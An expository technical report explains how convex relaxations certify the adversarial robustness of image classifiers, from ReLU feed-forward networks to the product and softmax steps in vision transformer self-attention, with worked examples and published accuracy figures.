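# Formal verification of self-attention in image classifiers: what convex relaxations can and cannot certify

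## Robustness, certificates and the vision transformer

An image classifier uses an image's pixel values to compute a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and after ordinary training, pixel changes too small to notice can often change their answer. An image altered to change the answer in this way is an adversarial example. Formal verification is the attempt to prove that, for a given classifier and image, no adversarial example exists within a stated limit on the pixel changes.

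Most such proofs rest on convex relaxation. The verifier replaces each nonlinear step of the network with a convex set that contains every value the step can produce and may also contain values it cannot, because worst cases over convex sets are much easier to compute. Researchers developed the method on feed-forward networks, which alternate weighted sums with simple functions of one variable. The vision transformer, an architecture from 2020, adds self-attention, a step in which the image's content determines how strongly each part of the image influences the others. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, call transformers "stubbornly harder" to verify than feed-forward networks and attribute the difficulty to the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights.

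### The verification problem

Let $x_0$ be an image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the list has 3,072 entries. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change allowed to any entry. Every entry may move up or down by as much as ε, independently of the others, and the permitted images together form a box around $x_0$:

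$$B_\varepsilon(x_0) = \{x : \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}.$$

A common radius for small vision transformers is 1/255, which is one step on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file. Even this box is too large to search exhaustively, because letting each of the 3,072 values stay the same, rise one step or fall one step gives about $10^{1465}$ images.

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. Write $f_c$ for the correct class's score and $f_i$ for a rival's. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, pose verification as a question about the smallest margin anywhere in the box:

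$$m^*(x_0) = \min_{x \in B_\varepsilon(x_0)} \; \min_{i \neq c} \; \bigl(f_c(x) - f_i(x)\bigr).$$

If $m^*$ is positive, the correct class has the highest score at every point of the box, so the classifier is robust at $x_0$. If $m^*$ is negative, the classifier mislabels at least one image in the box. With ten classes, the verifier can split the problem into nine separate minimisations, one for each incorrect class.

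Computing $m^*$ exactly is hard. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that the decision problem is NP-complete even for networks whose only nonlinear step is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. No known method is fast on every such network, so in practice people bound $m^*$ from above and below.

An attack searches the box for an image with a small margin, which gives an upper bound on $m^*$. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that lowers the margin fastest and moves them back into the box whenever they leave it. A verifier computes a certificate, a proved lower bound on the margin that is valid for every image in the box. If the certificate is positive, the classifier is robust on the whole box.

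Suppose the margin on the unaltered image is 2.0, the best attack reduces it to 0.6, and the certificate is −0.3. Then $m^*$ lies between −0.3 and 0.6, so its sign is still unknown. The distance between the certificate and $m^*$ is the slack, and here a modest reduction in slack could change the result from "unknown" to "proved".

### What a verifier promises

A sound verifier never certifies an input that somebody can attack successfully. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that certifies nothing is sound. A verifier that is also complete always either proves robustness or produces a counterexample, given enough time.

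Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, divide verifiers into exact ones, which take exponential time, and relaxed ones, which are efficient but incomplete. A relaxed verifier can fail to certify a robust image because its convex sets contain values the network never produces, and some of those values may have a negative margin. Incomplete bounds can also be used in branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) notes that this combination yields a complete method.

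The condition "given enough time" in that definition matters in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. The first verification runs on them took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 tasks with a limit of 116 seconds per task. That is real progress, but five inputs are far fewer than 3,072, and complete verifiers still often run out of time on image classifiers. A timeout leaves the user without a verdict, as an incomplete verifier can.

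A verification method can be mathematically sound while the software that implements it is not. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, did so once and another tool 955 times. These counts include faults other than certifying a fragile network. The tool with 955, for example, had a late bug that garbled its counterexamples. Rounding is a subtler problem. The proofs assume exact real numbers, but the programs compute with finite precision, so a certified margin of 0.0000001 might be positive only because of a rounding error. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi say that their fast implementation does not amount to a proof once rounding is taken into account. In one of their main experiments, on images of clothing, they looked for certified margins between 0 and 0.0001 and found none, so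 rounding is unlikely to have produced a false certificate there.

### Three accuracies and the truth between them

A classifier's overall robustness can be measured by counting the test images on which it is robust, but this count ignores whether its answers are correct. A classifier that answers "cat" to every image is robust on all of them but, with ten equally common classes, correct on only one in ten. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, likewise notes that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. The quantity of interest is therefore true robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the classifier gets right and on which it is in fact robust.

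Nobody can measure this share directly for a network of any size. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that are correct and proved robust, can only fall short of it, provided the verifier is sound. Accuracy under attack, the share still correct after a search for adversarial examples, can only exceed it. Take a test set of 100 images:

| Images | Original answer | Attack | Verifier | What follows |
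|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | wrong | not needed | not needed | count against accuracy already |
| 30 | correct | succeeds | no proof possible | fragile |
| 30 | correct | fails | no proof | unknown |
| 20 | correct | fails | proof | robust |

Ordinary accuracy is 80%, accuracy under attack is 50% and certified accuracy is 20%. True robust accuracy lies between 20% and 50%, depending on how many of the 30 images in the third row are robust. The attack found no adversarial example for these images, but the verifier could not prove that none exists.

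Attacks do miss counterexamples, and the competition includes a benchmark whose designers deliberately hid some where PGD has difficulty finding them. Verifiers also fail to certify images that are robust, and these failures are much easier to see. Shi and colleagues compare several verifiers on a small network for handwritten digits, using the first 100 test images. An older relaxation method proves 30 images robust, their own branch-and-bound method proves 71, and the attack finds no counterexample for 93. The network is the same in each case, so the older method failed to certify at least 41 robust images. Another 22 remain undecided, with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

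Checking the two limits against each other can also reveal errors. For another network in the same comparison, an earlier publication reported certifying 96 of 100 images, but PGD left only 92 correctly classified. Either at least four of those certificates are false or the two experiments were run under different conditions. The check cannot detect an unsound verifier if it certifies no more images than survive the attack.

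Figures from Ladner and colleagues can be used to bracket the true robust accuracy of a larger classifier, a convolutional network (a feed-forward design for images) tested on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2/255. It classifies 83.54% correctly. α,β-CROWN certified 66.04% and reached its 1,000-second limit on a further 6.58%, so true robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. This range is narrow partly because the network was trained to make proofs easy. For a wider version of the same network, 60.28% were certified and 14.33% timed out, so its true robust accuracy lies between 60.28% and 74.61%. Because the two ranges overlap, the wider network could well be the more robust one, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower.

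Published certification rates use different denominators. In the example of 100 images, 20 certificates give a certified accuracy of 20%, but they cover 25% of the correctly classified images, and papers report both kinds of figure. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi use one for their simplest digit models and the other for their fuller models on clothing images and photographs. Benchmarks often exclude even more images. Shi and colleagues remove those on which an attack succeeds and those that a basic verifier already certifies, leaving only the undecided ones. If a new method certified 15 of the 30 undecided images in the example, it would score 50% on such a filtered set, while certified accuracy would rise from 20% to 35%.

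Terminology also varies. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) calls the verified share "empirical robust accuracy", a phrase that many other papers reserve for accuracy under attack. The same phrase can therefore refer to either a lower bound on robust accuracy (the verified share) or an upper bound (accuracy under attack).

### From an image to class scores

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), applying a network design for text to images with as few changes as possible. The network processes a sequence of square patches instead of a sequence of words. An image of height $H$ and width $W$, cut into squares of side $P$, gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. The digit images in Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's experiments are 28 by 28 pixels in greyscale, so squares of side 7 give 16 patches with 49 pixel values each, and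 squares of side 4 give 49 patches with 16 values each.

The network multiplies each patch's pixel values by a trained matrix to get a fixed-length vector, the patch's embedding. It then adds a trained vector that encodes the patch's position, since otherwise the order of the patches would be lost. The original design also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token isn't computed from pixels. It collects information from the patches, and the network uses its final value to classify the image.

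Self-attention then mixes the vectors. Stack them as the rows of a matrix $H$. One attention head has three trained matrices, which produce a query, a key and a value for every row:

$$Q = HW_Q, \qquad K = HW_K, \qquad V = HW_V.$$

The output of the head, in the form that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced, is

$$\mathrm{Attn}(H) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

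where $d_k$ is the length of a query or key. For a single patch $i$ the formula unfolds into three steps:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j.$$

The attention score $s_{ij}$ is the scaled inner product of patch $i$'s query with patch $j$'s key. The softmax turns the scores in row $i$ into positive attention weights that add up to one, and the output $o_i$ is the weighted average of all the values. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores at a comparable size as the dimension $d_k$ of the queries and keys grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without this scaling, large inner products can push nearly all the weight onto one entry early in training, which impairs learning.

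In an example with two patches and one-number values, the scores in a row are 1 and 0 and the values are 2 and −1. The weights are about 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is about 1.19. If the first score drops to 0 and nothing else changes, both weights become 0.5 and the output drops to 0.5. The second weight nearly doubles even though its own score stays the same. The weights in a feed-forward layer are fixed after training, but attention weights change with the image, and a perturbation changes the queries, keys and values at the same time.

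A layer usually has several heads in parallel. Another trained matrix combines their outputs, and a residual connection adds the result to the vectors that entered the layer. A feed-forward block then processes each vector separately, applying a matrix, a nonlinear function and a second matrix, followed by another residual connection. Normalisation before each block keeps the numbers in a steady range. The network repeats this structure in every layer, and a final matrix turns the class token's vector into class scores. Some small models used in verification research omit parts of this structure.

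For a verifier, the important distinction is between linear and nonlinear steps. A linear step computes weighted sums with fixed weights, plus a constant, and needs no relaxation.

| Step | Operation | Linear? |
|---|---|---|
| Patches, embeddings, positions | fixed matrix, addition | yes |
| Layer normalisation | square, square root, division | no |
| Queries, keys and values | fixed matrices | yes |
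| Attention scores | query times key | no |
| Softmax | exponential, division | no |
| Weighted sum | attention weight times value | no |
| Combining heads, residual connection | fixed matrix, addition | yes |
| Feed-forward block | ReLU or the smoother GELU between two matrices | no |
| Class scores | fixed matrix | yes |

Shi and colleagues list six nonlinear operations in a vision transformer with ReLU: ReLU, products, quotients, squares, square roots and exponentials. A plain ReLU network has only the first. Products are particularly difficult because both factors are uncertain. Attention also spreads uncertainty, because every patch can draw on every other. After one attention layer, each vector may depend on every pixel of the image.

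Layer normalisation is the only item in the table that verification researchers often remove. It rescales each vector by its spread, which depends on the image. Batch normalisation, the usual substitute, rescales by constants stored during training, so it is linear at test time.

The substitution is one of several simplifications made to keep verification feasible. The smallest standard model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 12 layers of 12 heads and 86 million parameters, and the largest has 632 million parameters. The two vision transformers in the competition benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe have two and three layers of three heads and at most 76,000 parameters, over a thousand times fewer than the smallest standard model. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the largest standard model reaches 99.5% after training on some 300 million other images. Their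 designers made them shallow and narrow because verifiers could not handle larger ones, and set the perturbation radius at 1/255.

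## How convex relaxation certifies feed-forward networks, and where it stops

In a feed-forward ReLU network, each neuron computes a weighted sum $z$ of the previous layer's outputs, plus a constant, and passes on $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$. A verifier has to work out how far these values can move while the input moves within its box. A function of two inputs with two ReLUs is enough to show how the standard methods do this and what they lose:

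$$f(x,y)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y),\qquad -1\le x\le 1,\quad -1\le y\le 1.$$

If both sums are positive, the $y$ terms cancel and $f=2x$. If only one is positive, $f$ equals that sum. In every case $f$ is at most 2, and it equals 2 whenever $x=1$. Suppose we want to prove that $f$ stays below 2.5. Then $2.5-f$ serves as the margin. Its true minimum is 0.5, so the claim is true, and the question is which methods can prove it.

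### Interval bounds

The cheapest method gives every quantity in the network its own interval. For a weighted sum with weights $w_i$, constant $b$ and inputs between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the lower end is

$$\underline{z} = b+\sum_{w_i>0} w_i\,l_i+\sum_{w_i<0} w_i\,u_i,$$

and swapping $l_i$ with $u_i$ gives the upper end. ReLU never decreases, so the verifier simply applies it to both ends. Interval bound propagation repeats these two steps from the ε-box to the class scores. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, applies the same steps to any activation function that never decreases, such as the sigmoid.

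In the example, $x+y$ and $x-y$ each lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 2 and $f$ between 0 and 4. The certificate is $2.5-4=-1.5$, which proves nothing. $f$ could reach 4 only if both sums equaled 2, which requires $x=2$, outside the box. The interval method misses this because it bounds each sum separately, without using the fact that both depend on the same $x$ and $y$.

### The triangle relaxation

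A ReLU needs relaxing only if its input can take either sign. When the whole interval $[l,u]$ is positive, the neuron passes $z$ on unchanged, and when it is negative the output is always zero. Researchers call a neuron with $l<0<u$ unstable. Over that interval the graph of ReLU is a bent line from $(l,0)$ through $(0,0)$ to $(u,u)$, and the smallest convex set containing it is the triangle with those three corners. Writing $r$ for the neuron's output, the triangle is

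$$r\ge 0,\qquad r\ge z,\qquad r\le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

The triangle relaxation of a ReLU with input bounds $l < 0 < u$ has area $u|l|/2$. If a larger perturbation radius ε doubles both $u$ and $|l|$, the area quadruples, which is one reason certificates weaken so quickly as ε grows.

Every condition here is linear, and the weighted sums are linear already, so minimising the margin becomes a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard solvers handle exactly. In the example $l=-2$ and $u=2$, so the upper edge of each triangle is $r\le z/2+1$. Adding the two gives

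$$f\le \tfrac{x+y}{2}+1+\tfrac{x-y}{2}+1 = x+2\le 3.$$

The certificate improves from −1.5 to −0.5, which is still too weak. At $x=1$, $y=0$, both sums equal 1, and each triangle allows an output of 1.5, while the real neuron outputs 1.

### Linear bound propagation

Solving a linear program for every neuron is slow in a network with many thousands of them. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which needs no solver. It bounds each unstable ReLU with one line above and one below. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle, and the lower line is $\alpha z$, where any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is valid.

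The verifier starts from the margin, written as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU output by one of its two lines according to the sign of its coefficient. A positive coefficient takes the lower line, because a smaller output then means a smaller margin. A negative coefficient takes the upper line. The result is linear in that layer's sums, and multiplying by the weight matrix turns it into a linear function of the outputs one layer earlier. The verifier repeats the substitution, checking the signs afresh at every layer, until only the pixels remain:

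$$\text{margin}(x)\ \ge\ a\cdot x+b \quad\text{for every } x \text{ in the box.}$$

The worst case of a linear function over the ε-box has a closed form. Each pixel moves by ε against the sign of its coefficient, so the certificate is

$$a\cdot x_0+b-\varepsilon\sum_i |a_i|.$$

For $2.5-f$, both ReLUs have coefficient −1, so the rule selects the upper line for each and gives $2.5-f\ge 0.5-x$. The box is centred at the origin with ε = 1, so the certificate is −0.5, the same as from the linear program. The two $y$ terms cancel before the verifier takes any worst case, whereas interval arithmetic takes a worst case at every step and so loses the cancellation.

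The lines depend on the interval $[l,u]$ of every neuron, so the verifier must first run the same backward pass for every neuron in the earlier layers. For $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, the total computation grows as $m^2n^3$. Interval bounds can replace some of these passes, and Tang describes a family of methods that combine the two. His algorithm computes both kinds of bound where it can and keeps the tighter one, because linear bounds are sometimes looser than interval bounds.

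The lower bound on $f$ is an example of this. Both coefficients are now +1, so the lower lines apply. CROWN sets the slope to 1 when $u\ge|l|$ and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. Here $u=|l|$, so both slopes are 1 and the bound is $f\ge (x+y)+(x-y)=2x\ge -2$. Interval arithmetic gives 0, which is the exact minimum.

The area rule still helped on real networks. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN, which uses the rule, with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that required the two lines to be parallel. They averaged the largest radius each method could certify over 100 images, with a random rival class for each image. CROWN raised the average from 0.00134 to 0.00169 (26%) on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network and from 0.00823 to 0.00997 (21%) on a four-layer network for handwritten digits. The CIFAR-10 bounds took about 17 seconds per image on a single processor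 thread. CROWN also accepts any activation function that can be enclosed between two lines. Where the function curves downwards, for instance, the upper line is a tangent and the lower line is a chord. Smooth activations such as tanh added about 20% to the running time.

### Optimising the slopes

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treated the slopes as free variables and tuned them by gradient ascent on the certificate, a method now known as α-CROWN. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so the verifier can stop the search at any point and still be sound. For the lower limit on $f$, slopes $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ give

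$$f\ \ge\ \alpha_1(x+y)+\alpha_2(x-y)\ \ge\ -2\max(\alpha_1,\alpha_2),$$

and setting both to zero recovers the exact minimum of 0.

With the intervals $[l,u]$ held fixed, the best slopes give the same certificate as the linear program with triangles. Xu and colleagues found that tuned slopes can give a tighter one, because α-CROWN's intervals for hidden neurons depend on the slopes in earlier layers, whereas a linear program needs those intervals fixed. Tuning therefore shrinks the later triangles as well as choosing lines within them. It also runs well on graphics processors, which makes it ten to a hundred times faster than solving the linear program.

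This tuning cannot lower the upper bound of 3 on $f$, because that bound depends only on the upper lines, which have no free slope, and the intervals from −2 to 2 are already exact. None of the methods so far that treat the two ReLUs separately proves that $f<2.5$.

### The convex relaxation barrier of 2019

By 2019 there were many such methods, each somewhat tighter than the last. Salman and colleagues asked how much tighter these methods could get. They wrote verification as a single optimisation problem and let the verifier replace each nonlinear step with a convex function below it and a concave function above it, valid over a box of inputs to that step. This framework includes interval bounds, CROWN and the triangle linear program. It also includes dual methods, which search over multipliers on the constraints, where any choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound. For the usual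 activation functions, they proved that the best dual bound equals the best bound from solving the relaxed problem directly.

The tightest relaxation in the framework is the optimal layer-wise relaxation, which bounds each nonlinear step by the greatest convex function below it and the smallest concave function above it. For ReLU, these bounds form the triangle. The relaxation is optimal only for one nonlinear step at a time, over a box. The tightest convex description of the whole network is generally smaller, as the example with two ReLUs shows.

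Salman and colleagues computed this limit to see how far it is from the true value. They solved two linear programs for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, to get the tightest intervals the framework allows, and then a final program for each rival class. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. For comparison, they ran a fast dual method from 2018, the PGD attack, and an exact solver capped at one hour per problem.

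The table below shows results on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The accuracies are 100% minus the error rates reported in the paper. The last column counts images for which neither the attack nor the exact solver found a counterexample.

| Training | ε | Certified, fast method | Certified, optimal relaxation | Certified, exact solver | Upper limit on true robust accuracy |
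|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.02 | 64.89% | 73.59% | 86.52% | 89.84% |
| ordinary | 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 51.33% | 79.57% |
| on adversarial examples | 0.05 | 66.91% | 76.71% | 88.62% | 93.89% |
| on adversarial examples | 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63% | 83.75% |
| with the fast method's bounds | 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 85.55% |

In the first row, the optimal relaxation gained 8.7 points over the fast method but still fell at least 12.9 points short of true robust accuracy. It therefore closed between 35% and 40% of the gap, using an enormous amount of computation. For the network trained on adversarial examples at a radius of 0.1, it closed about a quarter of the gap at most. In the final row, the remaining gap was only 2.8 points, because training had pushed the network towards weights on which the bounds are tight. Tang reached a compatible conclusion by analysis,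 finding that the tightness of linear bounds can depend heavily on the trained weights.

A second experiment measured radii on ten images from each of two datasets. For digit networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest radius at which PGD succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the largest radius that the relaxations could certify. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was between 1.5 and 2. These ratios may overstate how loose the relaxations are, because PGD can miss adversarial examples at smaller radii. The sample is also small. The exact solver's results in the table are stronger evidence, since the images that it certified and the relaxation did not are certainly robust.

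α-CROWN, published a year later, did not break this barrier. The linear programs it can beat use loose intervals for the hidden neurons, while Salman and colleagues had used the tightest that the framework permits. Its achievement was to get close to the limit quickly.

Salman and colleagues suggested three sources of slack. Intervals for individual neurons discard the correlations between neurons in a layer. Loose intervals early in the network make later ones looser. Each unstable ReLU also adds a little slack, which branch and bound can remove. The loss of correlations matters most in the rest of this report. It has a close counterpart in self-attention, where all the scores in a row depend on the same query.

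### Relaxing several neurons together

In the example, the two sums $z_1=x+y$ and $z_2=x-y$ always satisfy $|z_1|+|z_2|\le 2$. The possible pairs fill a diamond with half the area of the square that the intervals describe. The triangles are valid over the whole square, including the corner where both sums equal 2, and the verifier pays for that corner although no input reaches it. If a bound has to hold only on the diamond, a better one is available:

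$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)\ \le\ x+1.$$

We can check this inequality case by case. If both sums are positive, the left side is $2x$, which is at most $x+1$. If only one is positive, the left side is $x+y$ or $x-y$, again at most $x+1$. If neither is positive, the left side is zero, which is also at most $x+1$. The inequality gives $f\le 2$, so the certificate rises to 0.5 and the claim is proved with no slack.

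Multi-neuron relaxations can yield such inequalities by computing a convex set for a group of neurons and their inputs jointly. Cutting planes are linear inequalities that a verifier adds to an existing relaxation to remove impossible points. Adding the bound above as a cutting plane removes the point $x=1$, $y=0$ with both outputs at 1.5. The 2019 framework covers neither approach, so its barrier does not limit them.

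Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that cutting planes and branch and bound can tighten verification considerably at small perturbation radii but usually become less effective as the radius grows. At larger radii, more neurons are unstable and the relaxation around each of them is looser. There are also far too many groups of neurons to treat every group jointly, so a practical method can cover only some of them.

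Chiu and colleagues divide the slack into two parts. Geometric loss comes from replacing the set of reachable sums with a larger, simpler set, such as the square around the diamond. Functional loss comes from using linear bounds that are looser than that simpler set requires. They show that α-CROWN has no functional loss on a ReLU layer, so the slack that remains there is geometric. Geometric loss is worst when the perturbation is limited by its Euclidean length, so that the permitted changes form a ball, because the box around a ball in $n$ dimensions reaches $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the centre. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that factor is about 55. Their method tracks how each weight matrix tilts and stretches the set. On five networks for digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, it improved verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods. These results are for ball-shaped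 perturbations, and the gains could be much smaller for the ε-box, where the input set is already a box.

### What later theory has established

The 2019 experiments left open whether the slack came from the particular networks tested. Different networks can compute the same function, and perhaps another arrangement of neurons would make the triangle relaxation exact. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is possible for every convex function of one input made of finitely many straight pieces: some network computes the function and the triangle relaxation bounds it exactly. With two inputs, no such network exists even for $\max(x,y)$.

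The obvious network computes $\max(x,y)=y+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$. With both inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, although the maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues proved that every finite ReLU network for this function has this problem on some input box. Their proof uses a small square around a point where $x=y$, chosen so that each ReLU in the network either never switches there or switches exactly along the diagonal. On that square, the network can be reduced step by step, without loosening its triangle bounds, to a single ReLU plus a linear term, which is the obvious network again with the same error on a smaller scale.

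The theorem concerns exact bounds, but a certificate needs only a positive bound. Baader and colleagues also cite an earlier result that for any continuous function on a bounded region, and any tolerance above zero, there is a ReLU network that closely approximates the function and for which even interval bounds are accurate to within the tolerance. Networks that are easy to certify therefore exist, but they may be large, and training may not find them.

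Multi-neuron relaxations can bound the maximum exactly if they include the right neurons. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, point out that the first such method, which groups only unstable neurons, gives no improvement here because the network has only one. Including the stable neuron that carries $y$ allows the relaxation to use the inequality $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)\le 1-y$, which lowers the upper bound to 1. Repeating this step bounds the maximum of any number of inputs exactly.

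Their main theorem shows that even the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation, which computes the exact convex hull (the smallest convex set containing all reachable values) for all neurons of a layer at once, can fail. In their example, the first layer of a network with two inputs produces pairs $(u_1,u_2)$ that fill a small triangle at the origin, with two thin spikes along the axes ending at $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The rest of the network computes $|u_1-1|+|u_2-1|$, whose minimum over the reachable pairs is 1. Any convex set that contains both tips also contains their midpoint $(1,1)$, where the value is 0, so the verifier cannot certify a lower bound above 0. Scaling up the final weights can make the gap between this bound and the true minimum arbitrarily large.

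Relaxing several layers together does not solve this in general. Mao and colleagues proved that if a relaxation covers only a fixed fraction of the layers at a time, however close to all of them, its error can be arbitrarily large on some networks. The proof adds layers that copy their input until the two parts of the network that need to be considered together are too far apart for the relaxation to cover both. They call the result a universal convex barrier, extend it to sigmoid and tanh networks, and have formalised all the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

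This worst-case result concerns networks built to defeat a given relaxation, so it cannot explain the size of the gaps that Salman and colleagues measured on trained networks. The same paper also shows that every ReLU network has an equivalent form that the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly, but the construction uses the exact bounds, so it doesn't help find them. More usefully, branch and bound never needs more cases with this relaxation than with a single-neuron one, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer.

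One can rewrite the verification of a ReLU network exactly as a completely positive program, a type of convex problem that is intractable in general. This is consistent with the universal barrier because the program describes the whole network at once. *(DNN)²* (2026) replaces the program with a more tractable relaxation, which constrains products of pairs of neuron values instead of bounding each neuron alone. The relaxation matched the exact answer in 95% of the paper's test cases, but tracking pairs restricts it to smaller networks. Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit of semidefinite relaxations, the broader family to which such methods belong, at about 10,000 neurons, while linear bound propagation runs on networks with millions.

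## Products of two uncertain quantities in attention scores

A feed-forward layer multiplies uncertain inputs by weights that are fixed after training. If an input lies between −1 and 1 and its weight is 3, the product lies between −3 and 3 and is an exact linear function of the input. The relaxation introduces slack afterwards, at the ReLU. In self-attention, both factors can depend on the image, first when queries multiply keys and again when attention weights multiply values.

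In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call the product of two uncertain quantities a cross-nonlinearity. They also apply the term to division, because softmax and layer normalisation both divide one image-dependent number by another. They rewrite $x/y$ as $x$ times $1/y$ and bound $1/y$ as a function of one variable, which leaves another product to bound.

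For an image split into 16 patches, with queries, keys and values of length 16, one attention head computes 256 scores from 4,096 such products and its outputs from another 4,096. In the first layer of the original vision transformer, however, the class token has not yet received anything from the image, so its query is a fixed vector and its scores are linear in the layer's inputs. In a one-layer model that classifies from the class token alone, the query-key products therefore cause no slack, although the products of weights and values still do. From the second layer on, every query depends on the image.

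### Four planes around one product

Let $x$ lie between $l_x$ and $u_x$, with midpoint $m_x$ and half-width $\varepsilon_x$, and likewise for $y$. Over this rectangle the graph of $xy$ is a saddle, which curves upwards along one diagonal and downwards along the other. Linear bound propagation needs a plane below the saddle and a plane above it. Since $x-l_x$ and $y-l_y$ are never negative, neither is their product, and multiplying out gives a lower plane:

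$$(x-l_x)(y-l_y)\ge 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad xy\ \ge\ l_y x+l_x y-l_x l_y.$$

The other three corners of the rectangle give three more planes in the same way.

| Plane | Formula | Gap between plane and $xy$ |
|---|---|---|
| first lower | $l_y x+l_x y-l_x l_y$ | $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)$ |
| second lower | $u_y x+u_x y-u_x u_y$ | $(u_x-x)(u_y-y)$ |
| first upper | $u_y x+l_x y-l_x u_y$ | $(x-l_x)(u_y-y)$ |
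| second upper | $l_y x+u_x y-u_x l_y$ | $(u_x-x)(y-l_y)$ |

The gap of the first lower plane is zero along the edges $x=l_x$ and $y=l_y$ and grows to $4\varepsilon_x\varepsilon_y$ at the opposite corner. If $x$ and $y$ are independent and uniform over their intervals, $x-l_x$ and $y-l_y$ have means $\varepsilon_x$ and $\varepsilon_y$, so the mean gap is $\varepsilon_x\varepsilon_y$. By symmetry, the other three planes have the same mean gap.

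Doubling both half-widths therefore quadruples the gap, whereas the vertical gap of the triangle around a ReLU only doubles when its input interval doubles. Planes are very accurate for tiny perturbations but lose accuracy quickly as the intervals widen, which they usually do from layer to layer. Dividing the score by $\sqrt{d_k}$ only partly compensates for adding $d_k$ products. If all the half-widths equal $h$, the mean gap of a score is $\sqrt{d_k}\,h^2$. For $d_k=16$, that is 0.04 when $h=0.1$ and 4 when $h=1$.

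The second set of products is a little easier to bound, because an attention weight always lies between 0 and 1. The weight's half-width is therefore at most 0.5, so the mean gap of one weight-value product is at most half the value's half-width. But the output sums one such product for every patch, so the gaps add up too.

A verifier gets the best convex lower bound for a product over a rectangle by taking the higher of the two lower planes at each point. Each plane touches the saddle at three corners, and together they divide the rectangle into two triangles along a diagonal. A convex function that stays below $xy$ at the corners of a triangle must stay below the plane through those three points inside that triangle. The same argument applies to the upper planes. In the framework that Salman and colleagues used for their 2019 barrier, the four planes are the optimal relaxation of a single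 product. The mean gap between the product and the pair of lower planes is $\varepsilon_x\varepsilon_y/3$, a third of the mean gap for either plane alone.

### When the factors move together

These bounds assume that $x$ and $y$ can take any pair of values in the rectangle. Suppose instead that both lie between −1 and 1 and are always equal. Their product is then $x^2$, which is never negative. But the lower planes, $-x-y-1$ and $x+y-1$, both equal −1 at $x=y=0$, so the relaxation allows a product of −1 there.

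A different convex bound over the same rectangle would not help. The rectangle contains the corners $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, where the product is −1, and any convex set that contains both of those points also contains their midpoint, $x=y=0$ with product −1. Neither corner can occur when $x=y$. The bound is loose for the same reason as in the earlier example with two ReLUs, where the verifier included a corner of a square that no input could reach.

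When sixteen such terms are summed and divided by $\sqrt{16}$, the relaxation allows an attention score of −4, while the true score is at least 0. The softmax exponentiates this score, and $e^{-4}$ is about 55 times smaller than $e^0$, so a patch with a substantial attention weight may appear to have almost none.

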